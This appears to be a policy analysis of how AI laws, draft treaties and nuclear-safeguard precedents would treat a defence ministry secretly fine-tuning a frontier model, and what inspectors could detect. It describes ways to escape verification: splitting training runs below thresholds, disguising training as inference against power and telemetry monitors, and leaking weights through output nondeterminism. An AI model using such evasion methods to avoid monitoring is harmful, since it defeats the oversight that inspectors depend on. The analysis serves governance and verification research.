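California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for the total compute used in the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It would take more than 200,000 runs like the ministry's to bring the example model from 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to the threshold.

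Developers of larger models must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law gives no compute figure for "substantially". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but this does not cover a copy the company chooses to give a ministry, because that transfer is authorised. The law has no general defence exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a company would have to consider criminal misuse of its model but not lawful use by the Pentagon.

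Only one of these laws dealt directly with copies of weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued an export control on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as part of a wider rule on the spread of AI technology. The count included later training such as fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned copy of a controlled model remained controlled. Models with published weights were exempt. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule.

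Even in force, the export control would have done little about secret adaptation at home, because an American company could have given its weights to the Pentagon without exporting anything. A treaty based on the same idea would also have to cover transfers within a country, since the company and the defense ministry are usually in the same one.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human rights treaty opened for signature in September 2024, has no compute threshold and no rule on model weights. Article 3 excludes national defence, in line with the organisation's founding statute. States may also exempt activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency might therefore have to meet a few general conditions that would not apply to a defence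 ministry reading the same reports for military operations.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and they expressly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Their agreement sets three limits:

- above 10²² FLOP, a state must report the run in advance, obtain approval and accept monitoring
- above 10²³ FLOP, post-training is banned
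- above 10²⁴ FLOP, all training is banned, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body authorises

The example model took 48 times as much compute as the last limit allows, so nobody could train it under the agreement. But MIRI explains that people may keep using models made before the agreement, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP, and may post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. Any further training of such a model counts as post-training. The ministry's run uses 1/42 of the compute that would require a report and about 1/420 of the amount that would be banned, so Article IV allows it without oversight or approval.

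The reason for tolerating old models is practical. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that developers have already released the weights of many of them. Nobody can prevent people from using those weights, but states can prevent large modifications. This argument is much weaker when only one company holds a model's weights, yet the agreement doesn't require states to declare where copies of such a model are. Its technical body can ask for the weights produced by a monitored run, which would give it a copy for comparison but no control over other copies.

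The monitoring threshold is also the same for training a new model and for modifying an existing frontier model. Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. That is a reasonable argument for models trained from scratch, but a frontier model modified with the same amount of compute is still a frontier model. The agreement bans post-training more strictly than other training, but it doesn't set a lower monitoring threshold for it. This may be acceptable for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence, but it leaves military adaptation below 10²² FLOP unmonitored.

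The articles contain no military exemption. They bind the state and every entity in its jurisdiction, so a defence ministry has the same limits as a company. The ministry could not use a forbidden run's purpose to excuse it, because the agreement presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence. The concession to the military is in inspections, where sites that are sensitive for national security may have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but say that someone must still verify what their data centres do. They also warn that states may see unequal treatment as unfair.

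A larger run would cause the ministry much more trouble. The reinforcement learning run estimated earlier, at 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, is above the monitoring threshold. The ministry would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training data, which could include old intelligence questions and simulated operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, whereas in the earlier version, the agency's silence for 30 days counted as approval. The draft includes rules on logging and copying in case the data is classified, but a ministry would still have a strong reason to stay below 10²² FLOP.

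The agreement's hardware rules could apply to the ministry's work at a smaller scale than its training limits. A state must place any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors verify how the chips are used. Low-rank adaptation of the example model fits on 16 H100s, so the ministry could do it outside a declared facility. Full fine-tuning would usually need at least 40, and so would have to take place in one. Inspectors there might notice the run, but the agreement would still permit it.

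An earlier draft treaty for a global compute cap is more explicit about the military. Each state would prohibit civilian and military development of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, along with their deployment, transfer, possession and use. The ministry couldn't lawfully hold or fine-tune the example model. Systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal if their developers and users could show that they followed suitable safeguards. The draft doesn't specify whether compute used for fine-tuning counts toward a system's total. It also leaves the creation of an inspection agency to later negotiations and relies at first on states to report their own hardware, so it provides little means of checking compliance.

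### The rules applied to the ministry's run

The table assumes that the ministry does the fine-tuning itself, in the same country as the company, and that the company trained the example model before any treaty took effect.

| Text | Does fine-tuning count? | Are weights controlled? | Is military activity covered? | Result for the 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but an outside modifier becomes a provider only above 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must secure the model | Not if exclusively military | No duty |
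| California's SB 53 | Yes, towards 10²⁶ FLOP | Large developers must describe their protection | No general exemption, but lawful federal activity is not a catastrophic risk | No duty; the model is below the threshold |
| Council of Europe convention | No compute threshold | No | National defence excluded | Outside the convention |
| US export control (rescinded) | Yes, towards 10²⁶ operations | Yes, on export, unless published | Exports only | No licence needed |
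| Earlier draft treaty | Not specified | Possession and transfer banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Unlawful, because the model is banned |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Yes: report above 10²², ban on post-training above 10²³ FLOP | No general control | Yes | Allowed without a report |

### Adding up small modifications

A limit on each run gives the ministry a reason to divide its work. It could replace the reinforcement learning run of 2.6 × 10²² FLOP with three runs of about 8.7 × 10²¹, each starting from the previous run's weights. The final model would be much the same, but each run would be below MIRI's monitoring threshold. Twelve monthly runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would total 1.08 × 10²³, more than the agreement allows for a single post-training run. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, which they call optimistic, sixteen H100s could complete all twelve in about 79 days of running time.

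Article V of the agreement forbids states from splitting up clusters of chips to avoid declaring them. Article IV has no matching rule about splitting up a training run. Negotiators could add one, but they would have to decide which runs to count as one.

A rule could count all the training behind a given set of weights. This would catch the twelve monthly runs, because each builds on the last, but not a ministry that made ten separate versions of the declared model for ten different tasks, since each version would have its own small total. Counting all of the ministry's training would include those versions, but also its failed experiments. MIRI's definition already partly does this by including large-scale searches in which engineers try out many training settings. If forty trial runs, each the size of the ministry's, counted as one search, two more would push the total over the monitoring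 threshold.

Rules based on a percentage also need a fixed starting point. Suppose an outside developer modifies a model three times, each time using 30% of the compute used to train it so far. If each new version counts as the "original" for the next, no step crosses the European one-third threshold, although the final model has used 2.2 times as much training compute as the first. The Commission's test is worded for a single modification, so it is unclear how it would apply to such a series.

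Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either in one run or in aggregate. This would cover large-scale fine-tuning that is deliberately split into smaller runs. For the example model, however, 15% is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ministry would have to repeat its run 30,000 times to reach that threshold.

Any running total also depends on records of runs that are individually too small to report. Requiring a report of every modification to every model would produce an unmanageable number of reports. Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at the end of 2024. A treaty could require reports only for modifications of declared models, however much compute they used. That would cover the ministry's run, but the agency would still need a way to detect the run if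 the ministry didn't report it.

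## How do nuclear safeguards follow material made from supplied material?

Nuclear safeguards also cover material made with safeguarded material. If a state puts safeguarded uranium in a reactor and extracts plutonium from it, inspectors have a right to check the plutonium too. A rule requiring states to report every modification of a declared model would apply the same idea to weights. The legal rules of nuclear safeguards suit weights fairly well, but much of the accounting doesn't, because a state can copy or adapt a model without using any of it up.

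Safeguards are the records, measurements, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses to check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Supplier countries add their own conditions when they sell fuel or reactors.

Nuclear safeguards have to follow material because reactors change it. Most of the uranium in ordinary reactor fuel is uranium-238. A few per cent is uranium-235, which splits easily, and enrichment raises that share. When atoms split in the reactor, they release neutrons, and some of the uranium-238 absorbs them and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium, which can go into new fuel or a bomb.

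### Safeguards on particular items

*The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/66, sets out the older rules. They apply to particular items, such as a shipment of fuel or a reactor, that a state has agreed to put under safeguards. Other material in the same country can remain unsafeguarded.

Two clauses extend safeguards to material that the supplier did not provide. The first covers any nuclear material that a state produces, processes or uses in a safeguarded reactor or plant, even if the state mined the uranium itself. The second covers material produced "in or by the use of" safeguarded material. For example, if a state surrounded safeguarded fuel with its own uranium, neutrons from the fuel would turn some of that uranium into plutonium. This plutonium would come under safeguards even though none of its atoms came from the supplier.

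The second clause also covers later generations of material. Plutonium from safeguarded fuel is itself safeguarded, so whatever a state makes with that plutonium is safeguarded too. The IAEA's first safeguards document covered only "first generation" produced material. An AI treaty would face the same choice about whether to cover a model fine-tuned from another fine-tuned model.

INFCIRC/66 limits the second clause when safeguarded fuel is only a small part of a reactor's load. If the safeguarded fuel contains less than 30% of the load's fissionable isotopes (the kinds of atom that matter for a bomb), only that percentage of the new plutonium comes under safeguards. At 30% or more, all of it does. A state can also have up to one kilogram of plutonium exempted, well below the eight kilograms the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

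Material that a state makes with supplied fuel stays under safeguards after the fuel is returned. Safeguards on the returned fuel can end once the state has separated out the plutonium, but they continue on the plutonium. Safeguards also end when the IAEA determines that material has been consumed, is too dilute to be useful or can't practicably be recovered. A state can also free safeguarded material by putting an equivalent amount of the same element under safeguards in its place. The system's one large weakness was that safeguards could lapse when the agreement behind them expired.

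### Safeguards on everything

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required a wider system for states without nuclear weapons. The IAEA set out the system's terms in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), or INFCIRC/153. This document is a basis for negotiating individual agreements and has no legal force by itself. Under these comprehensive agreements, a state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, wherever the material came from, so inspectors no longer need to show that plutonium came from a particular shipment.

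According to the IAEA text, full safeguards procedures begin when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, not at the mine. This starting point resembles a compute threshold because it spares inspectors from dealing with large amounts of less dangerous material. But once material passes that point, it stays under safeguards through later processing, whereas MIRI's draft treaty applies a new threshold to each later training run.

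The NPT also extends safeguards through exports. Its Article III, quoted by the NPT Review Conference (2000), forbids members from supplying nuclear material for peaceful purposes to states without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards. The same condition covers specialised equipment, so selling a machine can bring the material that passes through it under safeguards. A country that exports AI chips could similarly require inspections of the models its customers train on those chips.

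Countries that already had nuclear weapons when the NPT was drafted don't have to accept comprehensive safeguards. The United States and Britain, for example, have "voluntary offer" agreements that let them choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors.

### What American suppliers can veto

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act sets the terms on which the United States can supply reactors and fuel for civilian use. It requires a formal agreement with the receiving country, known as a 123 agreement. Congress tightened the terms in 1978, and they now normally give Washington a veto over four things that a customer might want to do:

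- transfer the material or equipment to another country
- reprocess used fuel, or otherwise change its form or content
- enrich the uranium further
- store separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium at a site that Washington hasn't approved

These consent rights also cover material that the customer makes with American fuel or in an American reactor. The customer must promise not to use any of it for a military purpose. Safeguards must continue as long as the material remains under the customer's control, even if the agreement ends, which closes the gap that INFCIRC/66 left. If the customer tests a nuclear explosive, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

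The law also covers knowledge. When the United States transfers sensitive technology, such as a design for a reprocessing plant, the same conditions apply to any plant the customer builds with it and to the plutonium made there. This is the closest parallel in nuclear law to distillation, in which a developer transfers an ability without handing over the weights.

The United States has given Japan and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, long-term consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel at agreed plants, so it doesn't have to judge each request separately. An AI agency would need a similar arrangement, because developers modify models far too often for it to approve each version.

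A veto over supplied material is also narrower than a ban on an activity. In its 2009 agreement, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess material, whatever its origin. The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 has no such ban, and Congress still had to approve it as of November, according to nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026). Instead, the IAEA would get access to any Saudi enrichment or reprocessing site and information about it, as Gulf News' *US Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'* reports. Critics object that enrichment and reprocessing offer routes to a bomb, and inspectors can report misuse of a plant more easily than they can prevent it.

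### Following one batch of fuel

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons loads a small reactor with 20 tonnes of uranium fuel. Twelve tonnes came from the United States and eight from the country's own mines and factories, all enriched to the same level. When the fuel comes out, about 1% of it, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium.

The operator can tell which plutonium came from American uranium while the fuel is in separate rods, but not after a reprocessing plant dissolves all the rods together. Governments therefore treat atoms of the same kind and quality as interchangeable in their accounts, and apply each supplier's conditions to a share of the output equal to its share of the input. In this case, American conditions apply to 60% of the plutonium, or 120 kilograms.

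The country then sells 50 kilograms of the plutonium to a foreign company that makes reactor fuel. The table shows what happens at each stage, first if only the American fuel had been put under INFCIRC/66 safeguards, then under a comprehensive agreement.

| Stage | Safeguards under INFCIRC/66 | Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 | American consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel arrives | On the 12 American tonnes | On all 20 tonnes | Given with the export |
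| Reactor makes plutonium | On all 200 kg, since American fuel is more than 30% of the load | On all 200 kg | Not needed |
| Plant separates plutonium | Continue | Continue | Needed for the American fuel |
| Country stores plutonium | Continue | Continue | Needed for the site that holds the American share |
| Country sells 50 kg abroad | IAEA must first be satisfied that suitable safeguards will apply there | Country notifies the IAEA, and responsibility passes to the buyer's state | Needed for 30 kg, the American share |

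If the buyer makes the plutonium into fuel and uses it in a reactor, safeguards end on the material consumed by fission, but any new plutonium is subject to the same obligations. One batch can be subject to several suppliers' conditions at once. For instance, uranium mined in Australia and enriched in the United States is subject to both countries' terms.

The IAEA and the suppliers therefore follow the same plutonium for different reasons. IAEA inspectors under a comprehensive agreement are checking whether any is missing, while American officials want to know which part they have a right to control.

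### India's test of 1974

India's first nuclear test showed the risk of a supplier relying on a general promise. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to run. India promised both countries that it would use the supplies for peaceful purposes. Neither contract provided for IAEA inspections because the IAEA didn't exist until the following year.

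India later made its own fuel for the reactor and built a plant to separate the plutonium. On 18 May 1974, it detonated a device containing that plutonium and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The United States and Canada had warned in the early 1970s that they would regard such a test as a breach, but the original terms neither expressly excluded explosions nor gave the suppliers a veto over reprocessing. India hadn't joined the NPT, so it had no comprehensive safeguards agreement, which would have covered the plutonium regardless of those terms.

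In response to India's nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, the main exporting countries began meeting in 1975 as what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the United States changed section 123 in 1978. The group's guidelines, as published by the IAEA (2011), require an agreement between governments before a supplier exports sensitive technology such as enrichment equipment. The agreement must include assurances that the recipient won't use the exports for explosives.

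Suppliers of AI models have relied on similar promises. Meta's licence for Llama bans military use, but that didn't stop Chinese military researchers from using the model to build ChatBIT. India's case suggests that a treaty should name the prohibited uses and cover both the model and what a state makes with it. Clearer terms might not have stopped India, but they would have made it harder to claim that the test was within the rules.

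### Withdrawing material for military use

Comprehensive safeguards cover peaceful activities, and the NPT bans nuclear explosives without banning every military use of nuclear energy. A state without nuclear weapons may therefore run a submarine on a reactor. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 sets out how it can take material out of safeguards to do so:

1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity. It makes clear that the use won't break a promise to keep the material in peaceful use, and that it won't make explosives from the material in the meantime.
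2. The state and the IAEA agree an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards won't apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful nuclear activity.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. Its agreement must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors therefore learn how much material has left the civilian system but have no say over whether the state should have a submarine.

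A supplier's terms can rule out withdrawal. IAEA (2022) notes that the exception doesn't cover material that the recipient may use only for peaceful purposes. Fuel supplied under an ordinary civil 123 agreement can't go into a submarine, so Australia, Britain and the United States made a separate agreement on naval propulsion for their defence partnership, AUKUS.

No country has concluded an arrangement under paragraph 14 in the more than fifty years since the IAEA published it, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia is negotiating the first one that would cover imported submarine reactors. *Naval nuclear propulsion* (IAEA, 2024), a report on the Australian programme, lists several questions that were still open, including when the arrangement would apply, how long it would last and when normal safeguards would resume.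 Fox (2026), speaking for the three countries, told the IAEA's board in *Agenda item 11* that the talks were still going on in June 2026.

Australia has offered physical safeguards as well as promises. It would receive complete, welded power units, and its 2022 letter to the IAEA said removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would disable the submarine. Australia also said it wouldn't enrich uranium or reprocess fuel for the programme, so it would lack the plants needed to turn the fuel into bomb material. According to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna, the AUKUS naval agreement, in force since January 2025, bars Britain and the United States from transferring nuclear material until the IAEA arrangement is in place.

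Brazil is a harder case because it has its own uranium and enrichment technology, so it doesn't depend on a foreign supplier for fuel. It is also developing its own reactor. Its safeguards agreement, which also includes Argentina, has a similar exception in Article 13, but this one expressly covers nuclear propulsion and the operation of vehicles, including submarines (IAEA, 2024). Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to negotiate the necessary procedures, according to a companion report also titled *Naval nuclear propulsion* (IAEA, 2024).

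*Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (Correio Braziliense, 2026) reports that the admiral in charge of Brazil's submarine told BBC News Brasil its completion date had slipped from 2024 to 2037. Engineers are still setting up the land-based laboratory where the navy plans to assemble a prototype of the reactor. Brazil fears that inspections could reveal sensitive details of the design. It told the 2026 NPT review conference that the submarine would use low-enriched uranium and posed no proliferation risk, but the procedures for checking this were still under discussion.

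South Korea became the third country in this position when it asked for talks in September 2026. It plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20%. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington wouldn't provide the uranium if consultations with the IAEA went badly. At the IAEA's board meeting in November, China argued that all member states should decide how to monitor the fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*.

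Governments and critics disagree about whether paragraph 14 is a safeguard or a loophole. The AUKUS countries say that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval propulsion and that the paragraph keeps it inside the safeguards system (*UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, from the FCDO, Britain's foreign ministry). Tariq Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that the three programmes exploit a serious weakness in that system. He expects them to involve thousands of kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. Both descriptions are fair, because inspectors learn from a declaration how much material to look for, but they can't measure that material while it is in a submarine at sea.

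### How weights differ from plutonium

Physics limits how much plutonium a state can make. A reactor like India's produces about one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day, so at 40 megawatts it could make no more than about 15 kilograms in a year. Inspectors who know a reactor's power and operating history can check whether the declared amount is plausible. By contrast, a state can copy the example model's 400-gigabyte file over a fast office network (10 gigabits per second) in just over five minutes and make any number of derivatives from each copy. Missing plutonium leaves a gap in the accounts, but copying a file leaves the original in place and unchanged, so an inspector who finds the declared file cannot tell from it how many other copies exist.

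Quantity matters less for weights too. One kilogram of plutonium isn't enough for a bomb, which is why safeguards can exempt small amounts. One complete copy of a model is enough to run it or fine-tune it, and the ministry can make more copies. Substitution also fails for weights, because a state can submit a second copy for inspection without giving anything up. With plutonium, a state that puts one kilogram under safeguards in exchange for another still has only one kilogram outside them.

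Dividing obligations by proportion works for plutonium because half the material has about half the potential use, but a model's abilities don't divide this way. The low-rank correction that the ministry might train adds less than a gigabyte to the 400-gigabyte model, yet it could contain all the military specialisation. Developers can also merge several models of the same design by averaging their weights. If a declared model supplies 30% of the average, the result may keep nearly all of that model's skill at some task or almost none. A treaty would do better to apply each covered parent model's obligations to the whole derivative, much as one batch of uranium can be subject to several suppliers' conditions.

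Such a strict rule would need a condition for ending safeguards. Nuclear safeguards end when a reactor has consumed the material, but running a model doesn't wear out its weights, and deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. Negotiators could agree to end safeguards on a model once its abilities had become common. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling to a third each year, then after about eight years a developer could match the example model with a run below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, and there would be little point in tracking the old weights. Following the nuclear rule on dilution, safeguards could also end for students and merged models that have kept too little of their parent's ability to matter. However, a laboratory can measure how dilute uranium is, while an AI agency would have to rely on ability tests, which can miss what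 a model does with better software or more computing.

### Which rules could apply to weights

Inherited obligations would suit models that share weights with a declared one. An item-specific safeguards agreement published by the IAEA counts any change to a material's physical or chemical form or composition as production, processing or use. A treaty could treat any change to a declared model's weights the same way, however little compute it took. The ministry's run of 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP would then create a duty to report, although that duty alone wouldn't help inspectors find the run.

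Nuclear safeguards cover plutonium made by the use of supplied fuel, even when it contains none of the supplier's atoms. A treaty could use the same wording to cover a distilled student model, which has none of its teacher's weights. Proving where the student's abilities came from would be harder. Inspectors know that a reactor or something like it must have produced any plutonium they find, because making plutonium requires neutrons, but a student's skill at programming could come from the declared model, another teacher or its developer's own work.

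A legal requirement of consent to transfer can also apply to model weights. A government could export weights on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on or fine-tune them for prohibited uses without permission. But like the rescinded American export control, this condition wouldn't affect the ministry in the example, because the ministry belongs to the government that would give permission. To cover domestic transfers, the treaty would have to give the inspecting agency a right to be told of them or to approve them.

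The ministry's position is closer to Brazil's than to Australia's in this respect, because no foreign supplier can delay its weights until an arrangement is in place. Declared withdrawal could still work as a procedure, since a state might tell the agency that a copy of a declared model had moved to military use without revealing the work. But the nuclear procedure depends on the same material eventually coming back to be measured. Checking a returned copy of a model would not show whether the ministry had kept duplicates, so the agency would need to control copying before the weights left.

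The nuclear precedent is weakest for the United States and China, which make most of the leading AI models. The NPT allows both to keep nuclear weapons, and neither has to account to the IAEA for material in its military programme or invoke paragraph 14 before putting a reactor in a submarine. A treaty that tracked declared American or Chinese models into military use would require both countries to accept a kind of monitoring they have never accepted for their own plutonium.

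## What could an inspector detect?

An inspector with sensors in a declared data centre could probably tell whether a group of chips was training a model or only running one. But the ministry's fine-tuning run is so small that most proposed methods would miss it or treat it as background. The ministry could also do the run on two servers that the agency doesn't know about. Tests that link a modified model to its parent don't depend on the size of the run, but they require access to the suspect model, which the ministry keeps on a closed network.

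### How training differs from inference

Training adds a backward pass and an update of the weights to the forward pass that inference also needs. An inspector could measure the difference in several ways:

| Measurement | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Regular cycle, about one per second in large runs | Usually irregular, as requests arrive and finish |
| Memory, for the example model | About 3.2 terabytes for full fine-tuning | About 400 gigabytes, plus the text in progress |
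| Traffic between chips | Large exchanges of weight corrections | No corrections to exchange, only intermediate results |
| Traffic leaving the site | Little, until someone copies out the finished weights | Steady stream of replies |
| Re-running a sample | Should give nearly the same updated weights | Should give nearly the same reply |

An inspector who counts chips can estimate the most work they could have done in a given time, but can't tell from the count what the chips are doing.

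Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small correction and leaves the original weights fixed, reduces some of these differences. It needs much less memory than full fine-tuning, and the update at the end of each step is brief because it changes few numbers.

### What power readings have shown

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made five-second recordings of 17 open models in training and in use, and of 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software classified the recordings as training, use or non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from its training data. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise, because the chip draws less power while it waits for its memory.

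The researchers then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways. They tested software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It recognised at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88%, depending on the model, when low-rank adaptation was mixed with ordinary inference. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised that rate to at least 98%.

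The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At worst, a run would take just over three times as long. That could ruin a frontier project that already takes months, but it would only delay a half-day run. All the recordings came from a single chip running models of up to 21 billion parameters, and every training recording contained a complete weight update. A short recording of a much larger model might miss the update.

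Chips also report their power draw, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Its software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training, so an inspector who checked 1,000 jobs that involved no training would get around 31 false alarms. The inspector could reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but would then miss more real training.

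Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise. The detection rate fell to between 43% and 87% when the evader had studied an earlier version of the software and used a method that the new version hadn't been trained on. The rate was at least 99.6% for disguised training that ran on several chips at once. The ministry's run would fall into this group, because the example model needs at least five H100s just to hold its weights.

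These results assume that the readings are genuine, and a state that controls its own computers could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for tamper-resistant counters and signed readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) examines signals that don't depend on trusted hardware, such as calculation speed and memory bandwidth, but these offer no cryptographic guarantee.

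A meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install and protect than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so the site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still detected 87% of runs within a day when they used the most effective disguise tested. In a small training experiment, that disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%.

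The ministry's run would not stand out in the same way. Kimpson and colleagues looked for one dominant training run, and their simulated data centre always has four small fine-tuning runs in the background, each with 1.25% of the peak computing power. Sixteen chips in a site of 100,000 would have about 0.016%, or one eightieth as much. The researchers also warn that at a site where some fine-tuning is allowed, the rhythm doesn't show which run it came from or how large that run is. Their power readings were all simulated, and they have yet to test the method on a real data centre.

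### Accounting for all the work

Even a perfect detector of training would tell the inspector little about which model the chips were training. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard this kind of sorting as useful but too coarse to verify most rules on its own. They propose that operators declare what their chips did, and that inspectors check both that the declarations are true and that they leave nothing out. Inspectors could draw on six layers of evidence:

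- security features in AI chips, which sign records of the models, code and data used
- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors for power and other physical signals, combined with re-running of sampled work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

To check a declared training run, inspectors could take the weights saved at a random point, repeat the next few steps on chips they trust, and compare the results. This would reveal some false claims, but it can't reveal a run that nobody declared. To find one, they would have to add up all the declared work and see whether it accounts for the time and power the chips used.

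Small runs can fall within the margin of error of such a sum. A site with 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, performs about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP a day. If inspectors can account for that work to within 1%, the uncertainty is 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, enough for 14 runs of the ministry's size.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 17,000 times as much computation as the ministry's run. Baker and colleagues think power sensors are unlikely to work well for small-scale use of a frontier model because of measurement error. They also consider whistleblowers and interviews unreliable there, because so few people need to be involved. Chip security features and network taps might still work, since they record the code and data directly.

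Those two layers also need the most development. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security features. Engineers often can't fix such flaws in chips once they have left the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The strongest network taps would require new designs for the hardware next to the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

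### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose placing taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would calculate a hash for each block of traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. The scheme would operate in four steps:

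1. The agency receives the hashes, and the operator stores the traffic itself.
2. Later, the agency picks some hashes at random.
3. The operator sends the matching requests and replies to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the work without showing the contents to inspectors, and checks that the replies produce the same hashes.

The agency is more likely to find a false record if it checks more records. With 3,200 checks, it has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. If only one record in a million is false, it would need about three million checks for a 95% chance.

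This method is better at detecting the use of an adapted model than the training run that produced it. If the ministry fine-tunes the declared model and reports its replies as the work of the original, the secure facility will often get different text when it runs the original weights. Suppose the ministry uses a commercial site with 100,000 chips, which Cankaya and colleagues assume would produce 200 million tokens a second. If the adapted model produced a billion tokens a day, that would be about one part in 17,000 of the site's output. The agency would need about 52,000 checks, each on the same amount of text, for a 95% chance of finding a mismatch, or about 142 checks a day for a year.

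Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with very wasteful record-keeping, the operator could store a year of traffic from such a site on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of what the data centre costs.

The assumptions about security are more demanding. The taps must cover every path out of the building, so someone has to check for hidden cables and radio links. The taps make it harder to get the results of undeclared work out of the site, but they don't prevent the work itself. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly, and an operator could hide information in those differences. The researchers estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips, about 40 megabits a second could leave unnoticed. At that rate, a one-gigabyte file, which is larger than the ministry's low-rank correction, would take a little over three minutes to send.

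The design has not been tested in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single connection at the edge of a data centre often carries 100 gigabits a second, over 2,500 times as much. Stock exchanges and military networks already use similar components, and Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. It is unclear whether a defence ministry would send its stored requests to the secure facility, even if no inspector could read them.

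### The smallest cluster that must register

MIRI's draft treaty requires states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Suppose that a cluster of exactly that size performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second on each chip, about 40% of peak speed. The ministry's run would take:

(2.4 × 10²⁰) ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 37,500 seconds, or about 10 hours

The ministry could therefore finish overnight on a cluster it never has to register, but it would have to use low-rank adaptation, because full fine-tuning needs more memory than 16 H100s have. Low-rank adaptation also needs less computation, so the run would take about seven hours.

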